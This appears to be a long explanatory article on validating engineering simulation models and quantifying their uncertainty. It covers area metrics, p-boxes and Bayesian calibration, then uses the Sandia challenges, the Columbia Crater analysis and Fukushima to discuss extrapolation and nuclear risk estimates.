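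They pick a radius, run the simulation for 100 random supply temperatures and plot the resulting distribution. They repeat this for ten radii, which gives ten curves. The band between the outermost edges of the curves is called a probability box, or p-box. For any temperature, the p-box gives a range of probabilities. A p-box doesn't need the expert weights that a logic tree needs, but the range can be too wide to settle a decision.

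Next they calculate the area metric at three lower pressures, using synthetic data in place of real experiments. The areas are between 2.8 and 3.1 K. Extrapolating them to the tunnel's operating pressure gives 3.27 K, which includes an allowance for the extrapolation itself. They widen the p-box by 3.27 K on each side, then by another 0.86 K on each side for the numerical error.

A single run of the simulation had predicted a test-section temperature of 85.3 K, comfortably above the 80 K limit. With the widened p-box, the chance of falling below that limit is between 0 and 25%, so the design fails its target of 5%. Most of the width comes from the random supply temperature and the model-form uncertainty. Roy and Oberkampf report that in their limited testing, model-form uncertainty was a dominant contributor even for relatively accurate models.

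Widening the band by the area does not guarantee that it will contain the real values, because the area is an average and some parts of the distribution can be wrong by more. In Experiment A, moving the simulation's edges outward by 2.5 gives a band from 95.5 to 104.5, but two of the four measurements, 94 and 106, fall outside it.

### When the averages differ

The simulation in the invented example predicts too little variation, and the area metric detects this in Experiment A, where the averages agree. In Experiment B, the measurements have the same spread as in A but are all 10 higher. The area is exactly 10, which is the difference between the averages, so the error in the spread adds nothing. The area equals the difference between the averages whenever the two cumulative curves do not cross.

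Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises*, criticise the metric for this insensitivity to shape, using an example from an ASME standard. Ten nominally identical beams deflected by 15.36 mm on average, while the simulation's average was 14.1 mm. The area was about 1.26 mm, the same as the difference in averages. It was still 1.26 mm when Eça and colleagues replaced the whole simulated distribution with its average, so a model that predicted no variation scored as well as one that got the variation roughly right.

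Ferson and colleagues described the area as "clearly not merely a measure of the difference in the means". But it is little more than that unless the curves cross to a meaningful extent, and a fairly small error in the average can prevent them from doing so. In the beam example, a difference of 8% between the averages was enough. The same problem occurs in the wind tunnel example, where the ten synthetic temperatures at one of the test pressures average 82.4 K, about 2.9 K below the simulation, and the area is 2.89 K.

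Roy and Oberkampf keep the predicted distribution and only move its edges, so its shape is still in the final answer. That is a possible defense of the metric, but if the shape is wrong, the band will be wrong too. Widening the no-variation beam model by 1.26 mm gives a range from 12.84 to 15.36 mm, and on the bell curve that Eça and colleagues fitted to the measurements, half of all beams would deflect by more than 15.36 mm.

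Eça and colleagues propose an alternative that adds the difference in averages to the area that remains after shifting the simulation to remove that difference. Experiment B then scores 12.5 instead of 10. The beam simulation scores 1.33 mm with its predicted variation and 1.63 mm without it.

### Few or noisy experiments

Poor data affects the two methods in opposite ways. Under V&V 20, noise widens the range for the model's error. If the measurement uncertainty in the first example were 10 instead of 2, the margin would be about 10, and the model's error could be anywhere from −5 to 15. Because that range includes zero, the experiment could not show that the model was wrong. If an engineer counted every range containing zero as a pass, a model would be more likely to pass when the measurements were worse.

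Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that random measurement error spreads out the data but not the simulation, so the area metric wrongly counts it as model error. Suppose the true value is always 100, the model predicts exactly 100, and the instrument has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The area would be about 1.6 even with unlimited measurements, although the model is perfect.

The area is also larger on average when there are few measurements. If a quantity varies with a standard deviation of 2 and the model predicts this variation perfectly, the area averages about 2.3 with one exact measurement and about 0.8 with ten. V&V 20 can use a single measurement if the engineer has a separate estimate of the instrument's uncertainty. Repeating the measurement reduces the random part of that uncertainty but not a calibration error.

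Poorly known inputs can make a model look better. If they widen the prediction into a p-box that contains the only measurement, the area is zero. Roy and Oberkampf consider this extra leeway appropriate, and the width of the p-box still shows the ignorance. But an area of zero may then mean only that the experiment was uninformative.

Researchers at Virginia Tech developed a modified area metric to deal with small samples. Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016), in *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, describe one version. It separates the area where the measurements are higher than the simulation, d₊, from the area where they are lower, d₋. The edges of the prediction then move by:

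(d₊ − d₋) ÷ 2 ± safety factor × (d₊ + d₋) ÷ 2

With a safety factor of 1, the upper edge moves up by d₊ and the lower edge moves down by d₋. The factor is about 4.5 for a single measurement and falls towards 1.25 as more measurements are added. For four measurements, the factor is about 3.3, which widens the band for Experiment A to 4.2 on each side, just enough to include 94 and 106. In Experiment B, the upper edge moves up by about 22, and the lower edge still moves down by about 12, although every measurement was above the simulation.

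### A test of four methods

Engineers can test these methods properly only when they know the true values the model is meant to predict. *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches*, a 2019 Virginia Tech study, therefore used a detailed flow simulation of a wing section with a flap in place of a real wing, and tested a much simpler theory of thin wings against it. The study compared four methods: the area metric, a modified area metric with confidence intervals, V&V 20, and a Bayesian method that estimates the model discrepancy from the data. A good method had to produce a range that contained the true lift and turning moment without being needlessly wide.

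The modified area metric generally did best when data was sparse or the prediction was far from the test conditions, while the Bayesian method did best when plenty of data covered all the conditions of interest. This is plausible, since a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions until enough data outweighs them. But the study used one kind of wing and one simple theory, and it came from the university that had developed the modified metric.

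ASME has been working on guidance about such choices for years. In the 2019 edition of its solid mechanics standard, it mentioned a forthcoming document on validation metrics, then numbered V&V 10.3. ASME's *VVUQ 10.2* (2021) includes examples of several metrics. In *VVUQ Metrics and Applications to Improve Your Research*, presented at ASME's April 2025 symposium, Harrison and Cannon (2025) described the metrics standard, by then called VVUQ 10.30, as "almost complete". They hoped it would stop engineers from writing that "the data looks similar". ASME's March 2026 list of its standards in this field did not include VVUQ 10.30.

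### The Sandia challenge

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how engineers would use all these tools to reach a decision. *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem Statement* (Hu and Orient, 2016) supplied data, models and a safety requirement for a simple fictional system. A company owned 450 pressurised tanks of "Mystery Liquid". One had exceeded a safety specification in a routine test, though no tank had ever failed. To meet the safety requirement, the chance that the stress in a tank's wall would exceed the steel's strength had to be below 1 in 1,000.

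Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, lists the answers from six groups.

| Group | Estimated probability of failure |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0075 and 0.0068, with high uncertainty |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 |
| D | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, with 99% confidence |
| E | 0, with low credibility for the simulation |
| F | No estimate, because the data was too poor |

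The highest estimate is 15 trillion times group D's, so at least one of those two groups was wrong by a factor of at least 3.8 million. Hu reports in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* that participants were split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision. Schroeder, Hu and colleagues (2016) found in *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* that the teams differed significantly in how they approached every part of the work, so the choice of validation metric can't explain the whole spread. Hu considered all six responses valid and said there was no "right" answer.

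Group C's range matches the one that Choudhary and colleagues published, and their paper describes how they arrived at it. They write that rigorous code verification has to come first for the later steps "to have any meaning". They did not know whether anyone had verified the supplied program, so they assumed it had no mistakes. When they refined the mesh, the stress did not converge at the expected rate. They suspected the cause was that the program altered the tank's radius by an amount that depended on the mesh.

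They therefore used a large safety factor, which made numerical error their largest source of uncertainty, at 24% of the stress. The calculated stress fell each time they refined the mesh, so they widened the prediction only downwards. This left the upper limit at 0.0034, and they judged the tanks unsafe using a mesh that probably overstated the stress. They needed 10,000 runs, and each would have taken 10,200 processor-hours on the finest mesh, compared with 105 on the mesh they used.

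The comparison with experiments also had a weakness. The experiments measured how far the tank walls moved, but not stress. Choudhary and colleagues converted the movements into "experimental" stresses using relationships they had fitted to the simulation's own output, so the comparison could not have revealed an error in how the model related movement to stress.

Last, they compared stress with strength by plotting the most pessimistic distribution of each and taking the probability where the curves crossed, 0.0034. But that is not the probability that a tank's stress exceeds its strength. If stress and strength are independent, the same distributions give a failure probability of about 0.0002, and the tanks pass. With no assumption about how the two are related, the probability could be as high as about 0.006, and the tanks fail.

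## Using a validated model outside the conditions in which it was tested

No tank in the Sandia challenge had ever failed, so none of the teams could compare its model with a failure. Safety questions often have this problem because the cases that matter most are severe accidents and extreme loads, which are dangerous or expensive to stage. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) quotes Schwer's remark that people originally developed models to predict cases where nobody could, or would, collect data.

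It can be hard to tell whether a case is outside the validation domain. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* gives an example in which engineers drop a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball from heights of up to 60 metres. They use the timings to fit a model with gravity and air resistance, then predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres. The height is clearly outside the tested range, but the softball is harder to classify. Its radius and density lie between those of the other balls, but its surface may be rougher or smoother than theirs, and the model has no input for smoothness. The report calls it an open question how to widen the prediction's uncertainty range to allow for this.

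### The discrepancy function

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed what became the standard way to include a model's structural error in a calibration:

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η is the model's output, x is the test conditions, such as temperature, and θ is the model's unknown parameters. The discrepancy function δ(x) is the gap between the model and reality under those conditions, and ε is measurement noise. Nobody knows δ in advance, so the analyst usually describes it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The usual version assumes that the model's errors are similar under similar conditions and, before any data are collected, equally likely to be positive or negative.

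Data cannot separate θ from the discrepancy δ. Suppose a real system produces 2, 4 and 6 at inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and the model is θ times the input. The data fit perfectly if θ is 2 and δ is zero, or if θ is 1.5 and δ is half the input. Unlimited measurements between 1 and 3 would not show which is right. At an input of 10, however, the prediction is 20 if θ is 2 and δ is still zero, but 15 if θ is 1.5 and δ has returned to zero by then.

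Inside the tested range, the ambiguity does little harm to predictions, because the sum of the two terms is right even if each term is wrong. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved for one class of problems that these predictions converge on the truth, although the parameter estimates can be unreasonable. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that researchers still widely consider the method the gold standard for interpolation. But the analyst's initial assumptions about δ can permanently influence the estimate of θ, no matter how much data is collected.

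### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, the work would be 0.65 times the effort x. With friction, it is 0.65x ÷ (1 + 0.05x), so an effort of 4 produces 2.17 units of work instead of 2.6.

An analyst who doesn't know about the friction fits a straight line, work = βx, to noisy measurements. The true value of β is 0.65. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives these estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

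| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate from 11 measurements is 3 standard deviations below the truth. With 91 measurements it is 6.6 standard deviations below, because the estimate has hardly moved while the claimed uncertainty has shrunk. The analyst may not be able to tell from the data that anything is wrong, because it takes many measurements to see that the real relationship is curved.

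Using the true efficiency would make the extrapolation worse. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. The line fitted to efforts up to 4 predicts about 3.4, 13% too high, while a line with the correct β of 0.65 predicts 3.9, 30% too high. The fitted β is too low partly because it makes up for some of the friction that the model leaves out.

O'Hagan's other example is closer to a safety problem. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools, and the analyst wants to know its peak temperature. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.24. Fitted to 91 measurements from times 0.1 to 1, a model with the wrong cooling law predicts a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55. Fitted to measurements from times 0.2 to 2, it predicts 14.8, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The second prediction is much closer to the real peak, but it is off by 6.8 of its own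 standard deviations, compared with 4.7 for the first.

Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy to the simple machine's model makes the analyst less overconfident. The range for β becomes much wider and no longer gets worse with more data, though it still misses 0.65. The measurements all lie between efforts of 0 and 4. Predictions at 1.5 are good and improve with more data. The prediction at 6 is acceptable but doesn't improve with more data, and predictions get worse at greater efforts. Far from the data, the discrepancy term returns to its prior mean of zero, which leaves only the miscalibrated line.

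Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then used knowledge of friction to constrain the discrepancy, requiring it to be zero and flat at zero effort and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), which discusses their work, knowing the form of the discrepancy beforehand is the only way to reduce the bias in the parameter. These constraints apply only at efforts of 1.5 or less, so to extrapolate, the analyst also needs to know how friction behaves beyond the last measurement, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

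Calibration can also make a structural error harder to detect. In one simulation in *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026), calibration compensated for most of a frictional loss that the model omitted. Testing parts of the range separately helps. When a weak error affected only one third of the range, a test of that third detected it 53% of the time, compared with 27% for a test of the whole range. But the error also distorted the calibration elsewhere, which led to false alarms in up to 14% of trials with 100 measurements.

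### New ways to extrapolate model error

A discrepancy term added to a model's output can correct only the outputs that engineers have measured. If they can measure the temperature on the outside of a vessel but need the temperature inside, correcting the outside prediction doesn't tell them how to correct the inside one. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (Portone, White and Hart, 2025) therefore puts the uncertainty inside the model's equations, at the assumption in doubt. The correction then affects everything the model calculates, and the analyst can make it obey known physics such as conservation of energy.

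In an example from Portone and colleagues, the true curve is 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³), and an analyst has 100 noisy measurements between 0 and 2. If the analyst assumes a straight line, the 95% range misses the data at x = 2 and does not widen further out to reflect the error. If the curve continued to x = 4, the line would predict about 7, but the true value would be 13. Portone and colleagues add a term c × x^α, with c positive and α greater than 1, and treat c and α as varying so that more data cannot reduce their uncertainty to zero. The new range covers the data, but the method still depends on prior knowledge, because the analyst has to suspect a gentle upward curve before choosing that term.

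The method is mainly meant to rank assumptions. Portone and colleagues calculate what share of the variation in a prediction comes from each doubtful assumption, which shows where further research would help most. They can do this before any calibration data exist. The method improves on changing one assumption at a time, but each share depends on the alternatives the analyst has written down.

*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) tested five methods on real data about mirrors used to make computer chips. Heat degrades the mirrors' reflectance, and experiments at high temperatures are costly and can damage the samples. The data had 100 measurements between 250 and 500 degrees. Li and Xiong fitted each method to the measurements at 400 degrees or below, then used it to predict the rest.

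| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Results inside the 90% prediction range |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and O'Hagan's | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian projected calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong's, without its extra term | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong's | 0.011 | 100% |

The orthogonal and projected methods both produced stable, narrow estimates of the model's parameters, which could easily have been mistaken for success. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the parameters very uncertain, yet its prediction ranges performed well.

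Li and Xiong's own method separates the discrepancy that would remain at the true parameter values from the discrepancy caused by using wrong ones. To do this, it assumes that the first kind averages to a known value, zero by default, over chosen parts of the tested range. Their simulated examples are weaker evidence than the mirror test because the true parameter value is always at the exact midpoint of the range searched, which would make any method biased towards the middle look more accurate than it is. The mirror test avoids this problem, but it covers only one system, and the data had been altered for confidentiality.

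*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends the less mathematical remedy of measuring several outputs or testing under several operating conditions. A wrong parameter and a wrong structure may look the same in one output but different in another.

### Predictions made before the experiment

Li and Xiong already had the high-temperature results when they tested their method. In a blind prediction exercise, teams submit their predictions before they see any results, so they cannot adjust their models to match them. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2018) describes three such exercises that Sandia has run on how metal tears. Each gave teams data from standard tests of a metal and asked them to predict how an unfamiliar shape made from it would break.

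In 2012, thirteen teams predicted the path of a crack through steel plates with a slot and several holes. The test laboratories saw two different paths. The organisers later found that the crack took one path in plates made to specification and the other in plates with slightly misplaced holes. The teams had only the engineering drawings with their tolerances. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, none of the predictions completely matched the experiments, though many were right about some aspects of the crack.

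The 2014 exercise used a titanium alloy, pulled slowly in some tests and quickly in others. This time the organisers supplied measurements of the actual specimens and more material data. The fourteen teams' predictions of load and movement were generally better. But some teams represented the grips and loading inconsistently, or did not allow for the heat that fast tearing generates. Few teams gave any uncertainty range, although they had data on how much the metal and the specimens varied.

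For the third exercise, in 2016, the organisers 3D-printed steel bars with internal cavities. Two laboratories broke nineteen of them, and all cracked in the same place. Fourteen institutions submitted 21 predictions, all with the correct crack path. In the preliminary results, the predictions were generally good on overall load and stretching, though only two stayed within the experimental range. They tended to overestimate surface strain early in the test and underestimate it near failure. The organisers also found clerical errors and misread questions in the submissions.

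The improvement is encouraging, especially because teams with experience of earlier challenges did particularly well. It is hard to tell how much of it came from better models, because the teams also received better data and the third problem had only one crack path to find. The exercises are also less informative about uncertainty than about accuracy, because the teams that gave ranges calculated them in very different ways.

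### Crater and the loss of *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* and hit its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes how engineers tried to predict the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Boeing's analysts estimated the foam's size and speed from film of the launch, and their estimates proved remarkably accurate. They then entered them into a program called Crater, which calculates how deep debris will go into the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

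depth = 0.0195 × (L ÷ d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ_P are the debris's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had developed the equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and later adapted it to tiles, using tests with small pieces of ice and foam. They had tested nothing larger because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

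| Property of the debris | Crater's tested or valid range | *Columbia*'s foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam was within the tested range for shape, density and speed, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. In the equation, tripling every dimension of a piece triples the predicted depth. Nobody had checked whether that held for a piece this big.

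Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the full thickness of the tile, which could have let hot gas burn through the wing during re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in its calibration tests and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The stronger layer was real, but no test with large debris had shown how much it would help. In relying on the calibration tests, the engineers assumed that a bias measured on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches would have the same direction at 1,200 cubic inches.

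Crater did not cover the part of the wing that failed, the leading edge, which had panels of reinforced carbon. For those, the team used a similar equation, calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted that the debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team judged that it would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the team never fully explained its assumptions to the mission's managers. An inspection of the wing would have replaced the extrapolation with an observation. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat protection system, asked by e-mail whether the crew would do one, but he never received an answer.

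*Columbia* broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. In July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, making a hole 400 mm across, as Graham Warwick reported for Flight International. The damage surprised the testers. The board found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate, according to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

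### Building up from components

Engineers who cannot test a whole system under the conditions of interest can test its parts. In *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation*, Shaw, Luckring and colleagues divide a system into subsystems, assemblies and components, and link each to experiments that could validate its model. Experts rank physical effects by how much they matter to the system's performance and look for gaps in the evidence. There are usually many gaps, so the engineers use a sensitivity analysis to decide which experiments to do first.

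This keeps most of the testing at a level where engineers can measure everything the simulation needs. But accurate models of the parts do not guarantee an accurate model of the whole. Shaw and colleagues report that in complex systems, a dominant source of the total uncertainty is how the parts interact. They also report that engineers commonly underestimate model-form uncertainty.

Nuclear engineers also have to account for size, because they often validate accident simulations against data from small test facilities, each covering one or a few of the effects that would occur together in a reactor. Lin and Dinh (2020), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network*, describe the NRC's approach, which dates from 1989 and uses scaling analysis to argue that small-scale results apply to a full-size plant. They object that experts' decisions about which data apply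 are largely implicit, so a reviewer may not notice a poor decision.

The Predictive Capability Maturity Model, which William Oberkampf and colleagues developed at Sandia in 2007, makes some of these judgements explicit. Reviewers rate a simulation from 0 to 3 on six attributes: how faithfully it represents the system's geometry, how well founded its physics is, code verification, solution verification, validation, and the treatment of uncertainty. They require higher ratings when a wrong answer would have worse consequences. An early design study might need only 1s, while a decision to skip a safety test might need 3s.

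The ratings describe how much work has gone into a simulation but don't estimate its error. Lin and Dinh add that reviewers may interpret the written descriptions of each level inconsistently, and that the ratings don't explicitly cover whether the test data apply to the intended use. This omission matters most in extrapolation. Their method turns the evidence into probabilities for how good a simulation is in a given scenario. They acknowledge criticism that their way of combining these probabilities with the simulation's predictions is arbitrary.

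A simpler safeguard is to state the conditions that the evidence covers. The National Academies' committee concluded that nobody can justify calling a model "validated" without qualification, and that a validation statement should specify the quantity predicted, the accuracy and the domain. In the ball-drop example, a cautious domain would include only the three tested types of ball, from 10 to 60 metres. A broader domain would include any ball with a radius and density between theirs. Nobody can tell from the data alone which is right, so setting the boundary is a judgement about the model's structure.

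### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Such systems are open, meaning that outside influences can always affect them and scientists never know all the inputs. If a groundwater model disagrees with a measurement, the model or an assumption about the rock may be wrong. Even when they agree, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model may fit equally well. Agreement therefore supports a model only to some degree, and Oreskes and her colleagues thought that calling a model "verified" or "validated" misled the public.

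Engineers reply that validation is meant to measure a model's accuracy for an intended use, not to establish that the model is true. The National Academies' committee shows that forecasters can measure their accuracy even though weather is an open system. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of next-day maximum temperatures were within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast. When the previous day's maximum was used as the forecast instead, the margin that covered 90% of days was 14°F.

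This is a good answer for weather forecasts, which forecasters can check every day against the quantity they predicted. It helps much less with a waste repository that must last thousands of years, or a reactor accident that has never happened. The models are intended for these cases, but there are no observations of them from which to measure an error.

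## What risk models leave out, and what the accident record shows

A risk assessment can leave out the accident that eventually happens. Analysts have methods for handling known omissions, but for unknown ones, regulators rely on protection that may still work in an accident nobody foresaw. The world's few core-damage accidents provide a rough check on the resulting risk estimates.

### Omissions that analysts know about

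In a screening analysis, the analyst shows that a missing item is too unlikely or too harmless to affect the decision. Sometimes this takes no calculation, as in Drouin and colleagues' example of an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise, the analyst compares an estimated frequency with a limit, and can leave out any initiating event expected less than once in 100 million years. The limit rises to once in a million years if the event is rare compared with the plant's core damage frequency and could damage the core only after at least two sets of safety equipment had failed independently.

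Each accident sequence that an analyst drops should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its type of hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. Small omissions can add up, and without the limit on the total, an analyst could split one important sequence into many small ones and drop them all.

In a bounding analysis, the analyst replaces a detailed model with the worst credible case. For example, the analyst might assume that every fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nobody puts it out. If the plant's risk is still acceptable, the analyst doesn't need a detailed fire model for that room. The assumed case has to be the worst in both frequency and consequences. An analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches across would not qualify, because a smaller or larger break might be more dangerous.

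Screening and bounding both start with an item that somebody has named. A case is credible only if relevant experts could believe it, so the "worst credible case" excludes anything they have not imagined or do not believe.

A wrong estimate can also lead an analyst to omit a known hazard. An analyst can leave out external flooding if a pessimistic calculation estimates that the largest flood the plant is designed for occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a 1 in 10 chance of damaging the core. The omitted risk should then be below 1 core-damage event per million reactor-years. If such a flood actually occurs once in 1,000 years and always damages the core, the omitted risk is 1,000 events per million reactor-years.

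One screening rule does allow for connections that nobody has noticed. If a sequence requires three operator errors, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying the probabilities gives 1 in a billion. Because the errors may share a cause that the model omits, such as an operator falling ill, Drouin and colleagues suggest using at least 1 in 100,000 for the combination unless a detailed analysis justifies a lower figure. The analyst doesn't have to identify the shared cause, but the rule covers only human errors.

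### Protection that does not need a complete list

The NRC applies five principles to a proposed change at a plant. The change must comply with existing regulations, be consistent with defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, increase risk only slightly, and be followed by monitoring. The PRA is mainly used to assess the fourth principle. According to Drouin and colleagues, defence in depth, margins and monitoring partly guard against failures that no analysis can include because nobody knows about them.

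Defence in depth began as the military idea of holding several lines instead of one strong one. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces its use in nuclear safety to a 1957 report that called for multiple lines of defence against a release of radioactivity. The paper compares the approach to a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine. Using different types of engine makes losing all power even less likely.

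The NRC describes four layers at a nuclear plant:

- a robust design that survives hazards and rarely starts an accident
- systems that prevent core damage if an accident does start
- a containment that holds the radioactive material if the core is damaged
- protection of the public, for example by building in thinly populated areas and evacuating people

These layers can work without a complete list of accidents. A sound containment holds radioactive gas whether the core melted because of a broken pipe or an unforeseen failure. Evacuation also works much the same way whatever the cause. Because the PRA cannot include unforeseen failures, the NRC says PRA results should not be the only basis for deciding whether a change keeps a reasonable balance among the layers.

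Safety margins work similarly. A vessel that can hold twice the highest pressure its designers expect will survive some accidents that they did not consider. Monitoring can reveal a wrong assumption before it causes an accident. An owner who tracks a pump's failures may find that the pump fails more often than was assumed in the PRA, even if nobody knows why. But monitoring helps only with problems that give some warning, and a flood that comes once in 1,000 years may give none.

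It is also hard to say how much defence in depth is enough. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues found that NRC documents had not defined the term consistently over the years. A more serious weakness is that one cause can defeat several barriers. Suppose three barriers each fail once in 100 accidents. If they are independent, all three fail in one accident in a million. If a shared cause also defeats all three in one accident in 10,000, they all fail in about 101 accidents in a million. The NRC acknowledges that complete independence may not be achievable for every accident. Defence in depth doesn't require a complete list of accidents, but it still depends on the barriers sharing no important weakness.

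### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan's coast cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site, rising much higher than the plant's design allowed for. It disabled most of the diesel generators, power distribution equipment, and seawater cooling pumps. Three reactor cores melted, hydrogen explosions wrecked reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped.

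The plant had several diesel generators, but the extra ones did little good when water could reach them all. An air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor, which did not need the seawater pumps, survived. Operators used it to power both the fifth and sixth reactors, which avoided core damage. Its survival shows the value of diversity in backup equipment.

The designers had considered tsunamis but underestimated the hazard. Even with a better estimate of the wave's height, a PRA could have missed much of the danger. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) point out in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that PRAs generally covered one reactor at a time and treated the plant as largely isolated from its surroundings. A tsunami can damage several reactors at once, along with the roads and power lines that their operators need. If three reactors each had an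 independent 1 in 10,000 chance of melting in a given year, the chance of all three melting that year would be one in a trillion.

### Counting the accidents

Sornette and colleagues count three to five core-damage events in about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide. The events are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, which counts as either one event or three. The count leaves out smaller accidents at early prototypes, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966.

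With so few accidents, the true rate could be very different from the observed one. The intervals below assume that accidents happen independently and at a constant rate.

| Events counted | Reactor-years | Observed rate per million reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 | 200 | 41 to 580 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 300 | 62 to 880 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 330 | 110 to 780 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 500 | 160 to 1,170 |

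Core damage frequency is defined per reactor, so counting all three damaged Fukushima reactors matches the definition better. But those three meltdowns had one cause, and the intervals for five events are too narrow because they treat the events as independent.

Sornette and colleagues give typical PRA estimates of 10 to 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years for light-water reactors, the most common type. At 100 per million, the expected number of accidents so far would be 1 to 1.5, and the chance of three or more would be 8% to 19%, which makes the record mildly surprising at most. At 10 per million, the chance would be no more than about 1 in 2,000. If the estimates are meant as averages for all the reactors that have ever run, the record is therefore compatible with the high end but not the low end.

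The gap is wider for large releases of radioactivity. Sornette and colleagues count two to four, while a PRA estimate of 10 per million reactor-years predicts about 0.1. They warn that no broad conclusion is reliable with such small numbers.

### Were the estimates too low, or the accidents outside their scope?

One explanation is that PRAs systematically underestimate risk. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the assumptions needed to calculate a core damage frequency are typically unrealistic and make the result too low. In particular, they say the calculation cannot account for dependence between the events that start accidents and the condition of the systems that should stop them.

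An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A plant loses grid power once in 10 years, and in tests its diesel generators all fail together once in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying these rates predicts that the plant will lose all power 100 times per million years. But suppose that one grid failure in 20 comes from a flood, and that half of these floods also disable the generators. The plant then loses all power about 2,600 times per million years, 26 times as often, and testing the generators in good weather would not reveal the difference.

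The costs of past accidents also suggest that risk models are too optimistic. Sornette and colleagues studied 99 nuclear events that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. They found that the frequency of events costing at least S is proportional to 1 ÷ S^0.7, so events ten times as costly are only about five times as rare. Compared with these data, risk curves from the 1970s underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar events by a factor of roughly 100. The comparison is not quite fair, because the data cover several kinds of nuclear facility and include lost production as well as damage, whereas the curves describe power reactors.

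When costs are distributed this way, a single accident can account for most of the total damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that Fukushima caused nearly 60% of the damage from 174 accidents, and estimated a 50% chance that an accident at least as costly would happen within 50 years. These forecasts are uncertain enough that a later analysis of 216 events, by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, put the period for the same 50% chance at 60 to 150 years. For the 388 reactors they considered, that is about 12 to 30 such accidents per million reactor-years.

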